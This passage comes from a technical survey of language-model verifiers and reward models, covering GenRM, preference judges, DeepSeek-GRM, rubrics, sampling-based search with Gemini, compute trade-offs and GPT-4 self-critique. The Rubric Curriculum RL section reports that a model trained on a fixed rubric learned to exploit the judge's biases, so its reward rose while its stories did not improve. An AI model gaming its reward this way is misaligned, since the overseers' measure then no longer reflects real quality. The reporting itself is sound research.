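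GenRM's check goes through the solution line by line. It accepts the prices of the cable package and Netflix. At the third line, it writes that the pair should cost $20 before the discount and $16 after it, and marks the line as incorrect. It carries the $16 forward, gets $26 and then $34, marks the remaining lines as incorrect and ends with "No". The probability of "Yes" averaged 0.0015 over 32 such checks, so the 32 probabilities sum to about 0.05 and none of them can be above 5%.

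Like the division check in the theatre example, this one works because it recalculates from the question.

A verifier can reach the right verdict without finding the mistake. In another problem, John is 28 and was twice as old as Jim 20 years ago, so Jim was 4 then and is 24 now. The wrong solution lets 2x stand for John's age 20 years ago, then subtracts 20 from it as if it were his age today. GenRM marks this step as correct and faults only the last line, which gives Jim's age as 44. It still reaches the right verdict because it solves the problem from scratch and gets 24. The verdict is enough for choosing among finished answers, but a model using this check to repair its solution would look in the wrong place. Verifiers for later systems such as DeepSeekMath-V2, which grades proofs, were trained to report real faults.

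### How much the written checks helped

Zhang and colleagues compared GenRM with four other ways of choosing an answer:

- a classifier trained on correct and incorrect solutions
- a verifier trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that raises the probability of the better of two texts relative to the worse one
- an untrained judge, which for the mathematics problems was Gemini 1.0 Pro with a prompt to write 32 checks of each solution
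- a majority vote, with no verifier at all.

Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 16 solutions to each GSM8K test problem, and a GenRM verifier built on Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, chose one. Accuracy rose from 73% for a single answer to 93.4%, higher than with any of the alternatives. GenRM beat the untrained judge, a more capable model, so the training evidently mattered.

The largest gain came on two simple word tasks, sorting a list alphabetically and joining the last letters of the words in a list. Gemma 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, was both generator and verifier. The verifier trained on lists of two to four words, and the test lists had five or six. Average accuracy rose from 5% to 45.3%, nearly as high as a perfect verifier could achieve with the same answers. The conditions were ideal because a program had written the training checks without errors.

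The 9-billion-parameter verifier was trained only on grade-school math problems, but it also raised accuracy on the competition problems in MATH500, from 28% to 44.6%, by choosing among 32 solutions. It needed only about five solutions to match the classifier's accuracy with 32.

The same verifiers chose among 32 answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro on the mathematics sections of MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Accuracy, in percent, was:

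| Subject | Single answer | Classifier | GenRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

Most of the improvement here came from having a trained verifier of either kind. Writing out the checks added 0.5 to 3.5 points, and added more in the harder subjects.

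The gain came from the written reasoning, not from the change to "Yes" and "No". Without a written check, GenRM was only about as good as the classifier or slightly better. We would expect this from the theory of usable information.

However, writing out the checks takes a lot of computing power. With 32 solutions and 32 checks of each, GenRM writes 1,024 checks for a single question. The next section covers whether that computing power would be better used to generate more solutions and take a majority vote.

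### Preferences in place of an answer key

GenRM's training depends on an answer key, and most of what people ask of a chatbot has none. Developers usually train on preferences instead. Someone compares two answers to the same request and records which is better, and a reward model learns to predict the choice. The standard formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each answer a score r and sets

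P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that someone prefers the first answer, and a lead of one point raises this to 73%.

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, replaced the scores with a written comparison. Their judge, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, writes a discussion of both answers that ends with "A" or "B". To train it, they adapted STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning. The judge wrote a comparison for each pair in a third of the training data. The researchers sorted the comparisons by whether the verdict matched the recorded preference, trained the judge on them, and repeated the process with the next third.

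STaR-SFT trains only on comparisons whose verdict matches the label, while STaR-DPO also uses those that don't match and teaches the judge to make them less likely. On UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 pairs of answers to general requests, the untrained model agreed with the label 52% of the time without reasoning and 68% with it. Training with STaR-SFT left agreement about the same, at 67%, while STaR-DPO raised it to 73.9%, level with the Bradley–Terry model. STaR-SFT's failure to improve the judge fits the earlier point about lucky guesses, since there are only two possible verdicts, and the method keeps any comparison with the correct one and uses no reference to improve it.

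Judges that wrote out their comparisons did better on unfamiliar material. Mahan and colleagues also trained judges on UltraInteract, which contains reasoning in mathematics, code and logic. On new pairs from the same collection, the reward models that write nothing scored about 94%, and STaR-DPO scored 90.2%. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a separate benchmark, STaR-DPO scored 87.2%, while the Bradley–Terry model, one of those that write nothing, did worse than chance. The Bradley–Terry model seems to have learned features of its training pairs that didn't carry over to other questions.

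In another variant, the researchers told a model which answer had won and asked it to explain why. A judge trained on these explanations matched STaR-DPO on familiar pairs but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the explanations differed too much from what the judge would have written itself.

The kind of help may also matter. Gemini had a worked solution to compare against, but it still had to find the error. A model that is told which answer won only has to justify that answer, and it could have justified the other one just as fluently. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the two kinds of help directly.

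### What "correct" means for a preference

Mahan and colleagues discuss a request to name two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark." The other lists sharks, whales and dolphins as common ocean animals. The untrained judge picks the longer list because it is more detailed. STaR-DPO picks the short answer because the request was for two species, and this counts as correct because it matches the label. But neither answer contains a false statement, and someone else might reasonably have chosen the list.

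With preference data, a verdict counts as correct if it agrees with whoever supplied the label. True and false positive rates can still be calculated, but they measure how well the verdict predicts the labeler's choice. If both answers contain the same factual error, a judge can get a perfect score without noticing it. If people tend to choose confident or long answers, a judge that does the same will look accurate. Some labels come from AI models instead of people, as in UltraFeedback, where a high score shows agreement with the model that supplied the labels.

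Disagreement between people also limits how high a judge can score. Mahan and colleagues cite a study in which strong language models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as experts agreed with one another. If each person's label matches the majority view with probability p, independently of the others, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.8 when p is about 0.89. A judge that always identified the majority view would then score about 89% against one person's labels, and a higher score would mean it had learned that person's individual preferences.

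### A judge that chooses its own criteria

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that the Chinese company DeepSeek built for requests of every kind. DeepSeek-GRM reads a request and one or more answers, then writes principles for judging them. For a question about a tax form, these might include accuracy and plain language. It then writes a critique of the answers based on these principles and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10.

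A preliminary experiment suggested that good principles help a model judge answers but are hard to write. On difficult chat questions, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters picked the better answer 59.1% of the time without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. With principles from GPT-4o, selected because they had led to correct judgments, it scored 68.0%. On questions about following instructions, its own principles didn't help. Some of the improvement from the selected principles may not be real, since the researchers used the right answers to select them.

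Liu and colleagues therefore trained the same Gemma model to write better principles and critiques, in two stages. For the first, an older DeepSeek model judged each training example three times. They discarded the wrong judgments and dropped any example that the model judged correctly all three times, because it was too easy. They also collected some judgments from a model that had been told the best answer. In some of these, the model skipped criticising the answers, especially on reasoning tasks, which is another sign that telling a model the verdict in advance produces poor examples.

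The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes its own principles and critiques and receives a reward for each result. If S_i is the score it gives to answer i, and answer b is the one that the label names as best, then

reward = +1 if S_b > S_i for every other answer i, and −1 otherwise.

A tie for first place therefore counts as a failure. When there was only one answer to judge, the researchers used questions with an answer key, and the score had to match the key. The reward depends on whether the principles lead to the right ranking, not on the quality of the principles themselves.

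Once trained, DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same answers many times, with new principles each time, and add up the scores. This evens out mistakes and makes the scale finer. One judgment can give an answer only ten different scores, but the total of 32 judgments can be any whole number from 32 to 320. Liu and colleagues also trained a second reward model, a classifier, to predict whether a judgment was right, and added up only the scores from the half of the judgments it rated highest.

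The reported accuracies are averages over four benchmarks. One sampled judgment scored 67.9%, eight scored 70.6% and 32 scored 71.0%, so most of the gain came from the first eight. Adding the classifier raised the score for 32 judgments to 72.8%, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. Without the principles, the accuracy of a single judgment made with the model's most probable wording fell from 69.9% to 67.5%.

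DeepSeek-GRM did worse than its average on questions that have a right answer. It picked the correct one of two answers only 59.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Making 32 judgments with the classifier's help raised this only to 63.2%, still below the 66.7% of a Bradley–Terry model of the same size trained on compatible data. DeepSeek-GRM had trouble working out the correct answer for itself, but it could compare other answers with one it was given. With a reference answer, it scored 91.6% overall, and its score on programming questions rose from 50.1% to 86.6%.

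This seems to conflict with GenRM's success in mathematics, where written checks beat a classifier, but the two models were trained very differently. GenRM learned from detailed checks of one kind of problem, whereas DeepSeek-GRM had to handle every kind of request and its reinforcement learning rewarded only the final ranking. Liu and colleagues suggest that a judge like DeepSeek-GRM needs stronger reasoning to examine answers thoroughly, while a classifier can pick up hidden features of the text. Their test of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, offers some support for this. R1 scored 95.6% on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, against 83.8% for a single judgment by DeepSeek-GRM, although R1's average over the whole benchmark was slightly lower.

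### Rubrics as rewards

Many later systems split a judgment into a checklist, or *rubric*. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) turns such a list into a reward for training. If c_j(x, y) is 1 when an answer meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, and the weights w_j add up to 1, the reward is

r(x, y) = w₁c₁(x, y) + w₂c₂(x, y) + … + w_k c_k(x, y).

An answer key is the special case with a single criterion, that the answer matches the key. With more criteria, an answer can earn partial credit. *OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to judge whether images match their descriptions, by asking a series of smaller questions about each image. Its verifier scored 0.684 on a visual-checking benchmark, only slightly better than the 0.672 scored by a verifier that gave a single true-or-false verdict.

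Researchers often use preferences to train a model to write the rubric. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the rubric-writing model receives a reward of 1 if its rubric gives the preferred answer a higher score than the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. This model is given only the request, whereas DeepSeek-GRM writes its principles after reading the answers, so it could fit them to an answer it already favours. The paper measures both whether a rubric separates two particular answers and whether it is faithful to the task. For the request about ocean animals, a rubric that rewarded brevity would give the preferred answer the higher score, but it would also favour an answer that named only one animal.

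Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, used rubrics to train a model on its own judgments, with no human labels and no stronger model as judge. They worked mainly on short stories, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model writes several stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for a criterion is the share of the other stories it beats.

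They had found that a fixed rubric soon stopped working. The reward kept rising, but the stories didn't consistently get better, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's biases. So they began with one criterion and added another every 100 training steps. The newest criterion got half the weight, and the older ones shared the rest equally. With three criteria, the weights were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

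The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. GPT-5.2 chose its stories over the original model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric. The 70.5% win rate with human judges is better evidence, because a language model's judgments of fiction may differ from a reader's. Motwani and colleagues also tried the method on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, where it improved on the original model by 14.6% and outperformed the other training methods they compared, including one that used a separate rubric for every question.

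## Gemini choosing among 200 of its own answers

GenRM learned to write checks from examples. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) studied how far a model can get without such training if it writes a very large number of answers and checks each one many times, an approach they call *sampling-based search*. They used a September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to both write and check the answers, without an answer key or outside tools.

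### Sample, check, compare

For each question, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes 200 answers independently of one another.
2. It checks each answer 50 times. Check j of answer i ends in a verdict v_ij, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the answer's score is the average, s_i = (v_i1 + … + v_i50)/50.
3. If one answer has a clear lead, the model returns it.
4. If the leading scores are within 0.05 of each other and the answers disagree, the model compares the leaders in pairs, 100 times per pair. It returns the answer that wins the most pairings.

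Each check is a long guided conversation. The model first rewrites the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and a proof of each, interpreting anything odd charitably. It then reads the rewritten version sentence by sentence and lists suspicious claims. For each one, the model has to confirm that the final answer depends on the claim, try to prove it, and, if that fails, prove a corrected version. It rejects the answer only if the correction changes the result or breaks the argument.

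### One correct answer in 200

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with Problem 11 from the second of the two 2024 AIME papers. The AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students. The problem asks how many triples of non-negative integers (a, b, c) satisfy both

a + b + c = 300 and a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000.

Some algebra turns the two equations into (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0, so at least one of the numbers has to be 100. If a is 100, then b and c add up to 200, which allows 201 triples. The same is true for b and for c, which makes 603. But this counts (100, 100, 100) three times, so the answer is 601.

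Gemini got this right once in 200 attempts. Its six highest-scoring answers were:

| Final answer | Solutions that reached it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 601 (correct) | 1 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 14 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 124 | 0.36 |

The most common answer, 1, presumably came from solutions that found (100, 100, 100) and stopped there. This answer is much easier to refute than to avoid, because refuting it takes only one other triple that satisfies both equations, such as (100, 0, 200). Even so, 18 of 50 checks accepted it, giving it a score of 0.36. A single check would have been unreliable, but 50 checks separated 601 from every other answer.

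A majority vote can't find an answer like this, and extra attempts only increase the wrong answer's lead. If the model's true rates are 0.5% for 601 and 62% for 1, then 10,000 attempts would give about 50 votes for 601 and 6,200 for 1. Voting removes random mistakes, but it selects the answer the model is most likely to give. On this exam, a vote over 10,000 attempts was no more accurate than a vote over 50.

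Best-of-N sampling needs the correct answer to turn up only once, provided the verifier recognises it. At 0.5% per attempt, the chance of that is 2.5% with five attempts and 63% with 200. (The 0.5% is a rough guess, since it rests on a single success.)

### Results on four benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues ran the method on the 15 questions of that AIME exam, on MATH500, and on two parts of LiveBench, a benchmark that draws on recent questions. The reasoning part of LiveBench has logic and spatial puzzles. The table shows the number of questions solved. The last column counts the questions where at least one of the 200 answers was correct, which is the most any method of choosing among them could solve.

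| Benchmark | One attempt | Majority vote of 200 | Checks only | Checks and comparisons | Any of 200 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (15) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH500 (500) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 | 137 |

All of these results come from single runs, because the method was too expensive to repeat, and the model is now more than two years old. On AIME, checking solved only four more questions than the vote, though the difference looks dramatic. The LiveBench puzzles are the best evidence, with checking solving 22 more than the vote. On MATH500, most of the improvement came from the vote, and checking without comparisons did slightly worse than the vote.

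The last column overstates the room for improvement on some puzzles. One type asks for three yes-or-no answers, so there are only eight possible responses and 200 attempts will usually include the right one by luck.

Zhao and colleagues also report that the method raised Gemini's scores above the published scores of o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, on all four benchmarks. When they ran o1-preview themselves, it solved 77% of the LiveBench puzzles, compared with 69% for Gemini with checking, but only 26% of the AIME questions, compared with its published 44%.

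### Why more answers made checking more accurate

Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini got a larger share of questions right as the pool of answers grew, with the number of checks per answer kept at 50. They considered only questions where at least one of the sampled answers was correct and a vote of 200 got the question wrong. A larger pool would be expected to make the verifier's job harder, as it seems to have done for Cobbe and colleagues, since each extra wrong answer is another that the verifier could mistake for a correct one.

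They call this *implicit scaling* and explain it by differences in quality between correct solutions. One correct solution may skip a difficult step or contain an error that doesn't affect the answer, while another may justify every step. The verifier is likely to find fault with the first and accept the second, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a fully justified solution.

Suppose 10% of a model's attempts are correct, and 10% of those are written clearly enough to pass nearly every check. Ten attempts have a 65% chance of including a correct solution but only about a 10% chance of including a clear one. With 200 attempts, the chance of including a clear one is 87%.

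A larger pool of answers helps only if the best correct solutions score higher than the best wrong ones. If some wrong solutions can also pass nearly every check, a larger pool will include more of them too. The effect therefore depends partly on the verifier, and there's no reason to expect it from one that relies on superficial features of the text.

### Comparing answers and rewriting them

The comparisons in the last step raised the number of correct answers by ten on MATH500 and by another ten on LiveBench Math. On MATH500, the top three answers to a question had an average score of nearly 0.9, so the scores barely distinguished them. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research which found that language models often overlook a mistake but can recognise it when told where it is. When two solutions disagree, at least one must have gone wrong at or before the point where they diverge, so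 the disagreement indicates where to look. The comparison prompt therefore has the model list the disagreements, trace each one to its source, make the best case for both sides and only then decide.

Rewriting each solution before checking it helped less. A model's working is easier to produce as a running chain of thought, but Zhao and colleagues argue that it is easier to check as a structured proof. They tested this by dropping the rewriting step from the prompt and combining 20 checks into one verdict on each solution. On 120 solutions to AIME questions from 2023, the full prompt accepted 93% of correct solutions and 7% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 13. Without rewriting, it accepted 89% and 12%, a ratio of about 7. However, the 120 solutions covered only six questions, and on a larger set of MATH problems, dropping the step only lowered the ratio from 5.1 to 4.7.

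Without this kind of guidance, models of the time were poor verifiers. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult pairs of right and wrong solutions from their experiments and used a short prompt to ask other models to judge each solution. GPT-4o accepted 76.5% of the correct solutions and 69% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The ratio for o1-preview was 3.2. When shown both solutions in a pair and asked which was right, GPT-4o chose correctly 43% of the time, which is worse than chance, and o1-preview chose correctly 84.5% of the time.

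The method also has to suit the question. One LiveBench task asks for a long list of numbers that match formulas to gaps in a proof. Such a list can't sensibly be restated as a theorem, and Gemini solved slightly fewer of these questions by checking its answers than by voting among them.

### What the same computing power could buy

The main objection to this method is its cost. A full check used about 13,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. With 200 answers and 50 checks of each, one AIME question used 130 million tokens, or about $650 at the prices of the time. On the other benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues dropped weak answers after ten checks, which cut the cost to about $200. They could have spent the money on more attempts instead. An answer was at most 8,192 tokens long, so the 50 checks of a single answer used enough tokens to write at least 79 more answers.

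On the AIME questions this objection fails, at least against voting, because thousands of extra votes added nothing. But most users have far smaller budgets, and at those budgets an extra attempt is still worth something. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses of computing power directly. They had models write S solutions with V checks of each. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost, measured in solutions, is

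C(S, V) = S × (1 + λV).

A majority vote uses no checks, so its compute is S. In the experiments with trained verifiers, which learned from written checks much as GenRM did, λ was 2. Eight solutions with 32 checks each therefore take as much compute as 8 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 520 solutions.

Earlier studies had usually compared the methods at the same number of solutions and ignored the cost of the checks. On that basis, Llama-3.1 8B with 32 checks per solution matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions. Once Singhi and colleagues counted the checks, it needed eight times as much computing power to match the vote and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%. Their other results had the same pattern:

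| Model and benchmark | Compute to match the vote | Compute to beat it | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, trained verifier, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, trained verifier, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, untrained, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, untrained, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, trained on MATH, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | nearly double |
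| Llama-3.3 70B, untrained, GPQA | not given | 256× | 2.5% |

The smaller improvements are not very reliable, because the test used only 64 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 2.5% of 64 is one or two questions.

Checking answers beats voting once more votes stop improving accuracy, which happened at around 128 attempts for Llama-3.1 8B on MATH. Checking also helped most on hard problems, where the correct answer is more likely to be in the minority. On the hardest level of MATH, the relative improvement was as high as 30%. The quality of the checks also mattered, as the trained version of Llama-3.1 8B needed as little as a sixteenth of the computing power that the untrained one needed to reach the same accuracy.

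Singhi and colleagues also found that, for Llama-3.1 8B, the ideal number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the ideal number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. With ten times the compute, the best split would therefore use about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

A third option is to let the model think for longer the first time. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen3-4B up to 4,096 tokens per problem on MATH500, and it solved 59.0%. Asking it to check every answer and correct the ones that failed raised this to 75.5%. Checking only the answers that a small classifier judged likely to benefit raised it to 76.3%. Doubling the limit on the first attempt to 8,192 tokens, without checking, gave 76.0% and used 28% fewer tokens than selective checking. Many of the original failures were attempts that ran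 out of tokens, so much of the apparent benefit of checking came from having more tokens to finish.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%, because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. A vote over five attempts raised accuracy to 78.4%, but took about five times as much computation as a single attempt.

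More elaborate checks haven't clearly beaten voting. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a system that rewrites an answer as a series of small justified steps, has open models judge each step, and declines to answer if it can't get every step accepted. On 100 GPQA questions, it answered 35% of the time and got 87.6% of those answers right. A vote over eight attempts, which produces about as much text and could also decline when agreement was low, answered 35% of the questions too and got 82.9% of them right. With so few answers, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points in the vote's favour to 18 in the system's. A vote over 30 attempts, with about one and a half times the system's total token budget, answered 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of them right.

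### Combining votes with scores

Votes and verifier scores carry different information, so it makes sense to use both. The simplest way to do this is a *weighted vote*, which adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. In the theatre example, three attempts gave 1581 and one gave the correct 1591. If the verifier gives the correct solution 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.2 each, 1591 wins by 0.9 to 0.6. If the wrong ones get 0.4 each instead, 1581 wins by 1.2 to 0.9.

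Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, tested this with a cheap verifier, a discriminative reward model of 1.5 billion parameters that scored the answers of a 32-billion-parameter generator. They also tried a rule called *pessimistic verification*, which uses the average score but penalises rare answers. If n_a of the N solutions reach answer a, the rule picks the answer with the highest value of

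(average score of a) − α × ln N / (n_a + 1),

where α sets the size of the penalty. They used α = 0.5.

On the 2025 AIME, the generator solved 51.9% of the problems in one attempt. With 32 attempts, the vote reached 66.6%. Picking the solution with the highest score reached only 60.8%, because a single wrong solution with a high score could determine the answer. The weighted vote reached 68.8% and pessimistic verification 69.1%. Scoring the 32 solutions added just 2% to the compute used to generate them, whereas having a large generative verifier write one check of each would have added about 155%. At small and moderate compute budgets, combining scores with votes therefore beat written checks. Written checks did better only beyond roughly the compute needed to generate 35 solutions, and then only with more than one check of each.

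Weighted voting and pessimistic verification protect against a rare wrong answer with a high verifier score by favoring common answers, but this means they can also reject a rare correct answer, as the AIME problem with 601 triples shows. In a weighted vote, the single correct solution would contribute 0.98, and the 124 solutions that answered 1 would outweigh it if their scores averaged just 0.008. Pessimistic verification would subtract 1.32 from the score of 601 and only 0.02 from that of the common answer, so 601 would lose even if every solution that answered 1 had scored zero. Picking the highest score is better only when the verifier is reliable enough to justify overruling the most common answer.

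Neither rule can help if no attempt is correct. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using the verifier while the model is still writing. The generator proposes the next step. One model estimates the probability V that the step is correct, and another estimates the probability Q that a solution continuing from there will reach the right answer. The method accepts the step with probability (V × Q)^α, and otherwise the generator proposes another. After five rejections, the method picks one of the five rejected steps at random, with higher-scoring steps more likely to be picked. It produces five solutions this way and takes an ordinary majority vote.

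The aim is to sample solutions y to a question x in proportion to

P(y | x) × V(y | x)^α,

where P is the generator's own probability and V(y | x) is the verifier's estimate that the whole solution is correct. If α is 1 and the verifier's probabilities are accurate, Bayes' rule makes this exactly the distribution of the generator's solutions given that they are correct. A larger α puts more trust in the verifier. At α = 10, a solution rated 0.9 gets about 357 times the weight of an equally likely one rated 0.5, instead of 1.8 times.

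Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator and 7-billion-parameter verifiers that output scores without writing any reasoning. Average accuracy was 47.9% for one attempt, 56.2% for a plain vote over 25 attempts, 59.4% for a weighted vote over 25, and 63.1% for the method with α = 10. The method used about 15% more computation than the weighted vote but more than six times as much as the plain vote, mostly because the verifiers were much larger than the generator.

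A search that kept only the partial solutions whose steps the verifier scored highest averaged 46.0%, which was worse than a single unguided attempt, even though it used more computing power than the new method. It tended to favour steps that were correct but didn't help solve the problem, such as working out one more term of a sequence.

The method can also go wrong when the verifier doesn't suit the task. One question asks whether the word "pink" would be on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property", which it would, because it falls between them alphabetically. The plain vote got this right, but the weighted vote and the new method got it wrong. The verifier gave higher scores to solutions based on the idea that pink has nothing to do with parrots or property. The solutions with the right answer also contained bad reasoning. One concluded that the word would not be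 on the page but selected "yes" anyway, and the verifier gave it a score of 0.001.

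## GPT-4 checking its own puzzle solutions and plans

Gemini could pick out a rare correct answer when it checked every candidate 50 times with a long, guided prompt. Most earlier proposals for self-checking used a simpler loop, in which a model criticises its answer and tries again until it finds nothing wrong. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this kind of loop with GPT-4 and found that it usually lowered accuracy. Their study is the strongest early evidence against self-verification.

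They attributed the optimism about such loops to complexity theory, since many puzzles take far less work to check than to solve. They considered this difference irrelevant if a language model works by *approximate retrieval*, meaning that it produces text resembling its training text instead of carrying out a procedure. The contents of the training text would then matter instead. *Position*, a paper from the same group (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), adds that there is no particular reason to expect relevant critiques from a model trained only on correct material and not on "corrections data".

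### Four puzzles and a loop

GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each of four kinds:

- **Game of 24.** Combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 1, 1, 4 and 6, one solution is 6 × 4 × 1 × 1.
- **Graph colouring.** Give each point in a network one of a few colours, so that no two connected points match.
- **Blocksworld.** Plan a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time.
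- **Mystery Blocksworld.** Solve the same kind of problem with misleading names for the actions and conditions, such as an action called "succumb". The renaming makes no difference to a planning program, but it should hurt a system that relies on retrieval.

After each attempt, the researchers used a separate prompt to ask GPT-4 to judge the solution and explain any fault. If GPT-4 accepted the solution, the loop stopped. Otherwise, GPT-4 tried again with all its earlier attempts and critiques in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4 as the judge with sound verifiers: an arithmetic library, a short program that compares the colours along each edge, and a plan validator called VAL. They also repeated the original question up to 15 times with no feedback, stopping when the sound verifier accepted an answer.

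The share of problems solved, in percent, was:

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Sound verifier, told only "wrong" | Sound verifier, told the first error | Sound verifier, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld.

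### What GPT-4's acceptance was worth

To measure the verdicts separately, Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 judge a larger set of solutions. They constructed most of these themselves, some correct, some with a single error and some random, and took the rest from GPT-4's own attempts. The error rates give a likelihood ratio for each task:

| Task | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
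|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 79.3% | 10.4% | 7.6 |
| Graph colouring | 4.2% | 6.5% | 0.65 |
| Blocksworld | 84.5% | 18.6% | 4.6 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2.9% | 0.5% | 5.8 |

In graph colouring the ratio is below 1, so the colourings GPT-4 accepted were less likely to be correct than those it rejected. But it accepted only 30 colourings, 5 of them correct, so the true ratio could well be 1. Either way the verdicts were useless, because GPT-4 judged 72.4% of the colourings correctly, and rejecting every colouring would have been right 76.4% of the time. The Mystery Blocksworld ratio is based on only five acceptances and means very little. The Blocksworld ratio is approximate because the published figures are inconsistent. The error counts imply that 82% of verdicts were right, but the reported accuracy is 71.8%.

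These rates explain the collapse in graph colouring. GPT-4 would have rejected about 15 of the 16 colourings that were right at the first attempt. The loop then moved on to later attempts, which were worse because the critiques cited many edges that were not in the graph. Even among critiques of correct colourings, 72 of 100 cited at least one such edge.

One published example is a graph-colouring puzzle with 14 points, 17 edges and three colours. GPT-4's only mistake in its second attempt was giving points 3 and 11, which share an edge, the same colour. Recolouring point 3 would have solved the puzzle. When GPT-4 critiqued this attempt, it missed that mistake and listed three others, all on edges that don't exist. Its next attempt had two real mistakes.

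GPT-4's critiques of plans were also poor. It had written 40 plans that couldn't be carried out in Blocksworld. It rejected 25 of these, but never correctly identified the first impossible move and why it was impossible. The self-checking loop still helped in Blocksworld, probably because GPT-4 rarely rejected correct plans, accepting 53 of its 55.

### Why a ratio of 7.6 wasn't enough

The result for Game of 24 is more puzzling, because an acceptance with a ratio of 7.6 is good evidence. Part of the explanation is that GPT-4 solved few of these problems. With prior odds of 1 to 19, an acceptance raises the probability that the answer is correct to only 29%. Repetition makes this worse, because each round is another chance to accept a wrong answer. If GPT-4 has an independent 10.4% chance of accepting each wrong answer, it has an 81% chance of accepting one within 15 rounds on a problem it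 can't solve.

But this can't be the whole explanation, since 29% is still much better than 5%. The error rates were measured almost entirely on expressions that the researchers had constructed, and GPT-4 was worse at judging its own, getting 71 of 100 judgments right. If about five of those 100 expressions were correct, as the one-attempt score suggests, the likelihood ratio was at most 3.3. The critiques also tended to suggest wrong solutions, which probably made later attempts worse. The fall from 5% to 3% is a difference of two problems, so the safest conclusion is that the loop didn't improve the score.

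Prompting GPT-4 to work through the check step by step before giving its verdict removed most of the problem. GPT-4 then accepted 95.7% of correct expressions and 0.2% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 490, and the loop solved 32% of the problems. Each check required 17 times as much output.

The same change did little for the other tasks. In graph colouring the ratio rose to 3.7, but GPT-4 still rejected 60% of correct colourings and the loop solved none of the 100 problems. Blocksworld stayed about the same, at 53%.

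### Guessing again

With a sound verifier and no feedback, the loop measures pass@15. This setup kept most of the gain in three of the four tasks. It also used fewer tokens, because the prompt didn't grow with every failure. With 25 attempts, it solved 42% of the Game of 24 problems and 44% of the colouring problems, more than any version with feedback. A majority vote over 15 attempts did no better than a single attempt, so the gain came from the verifier.

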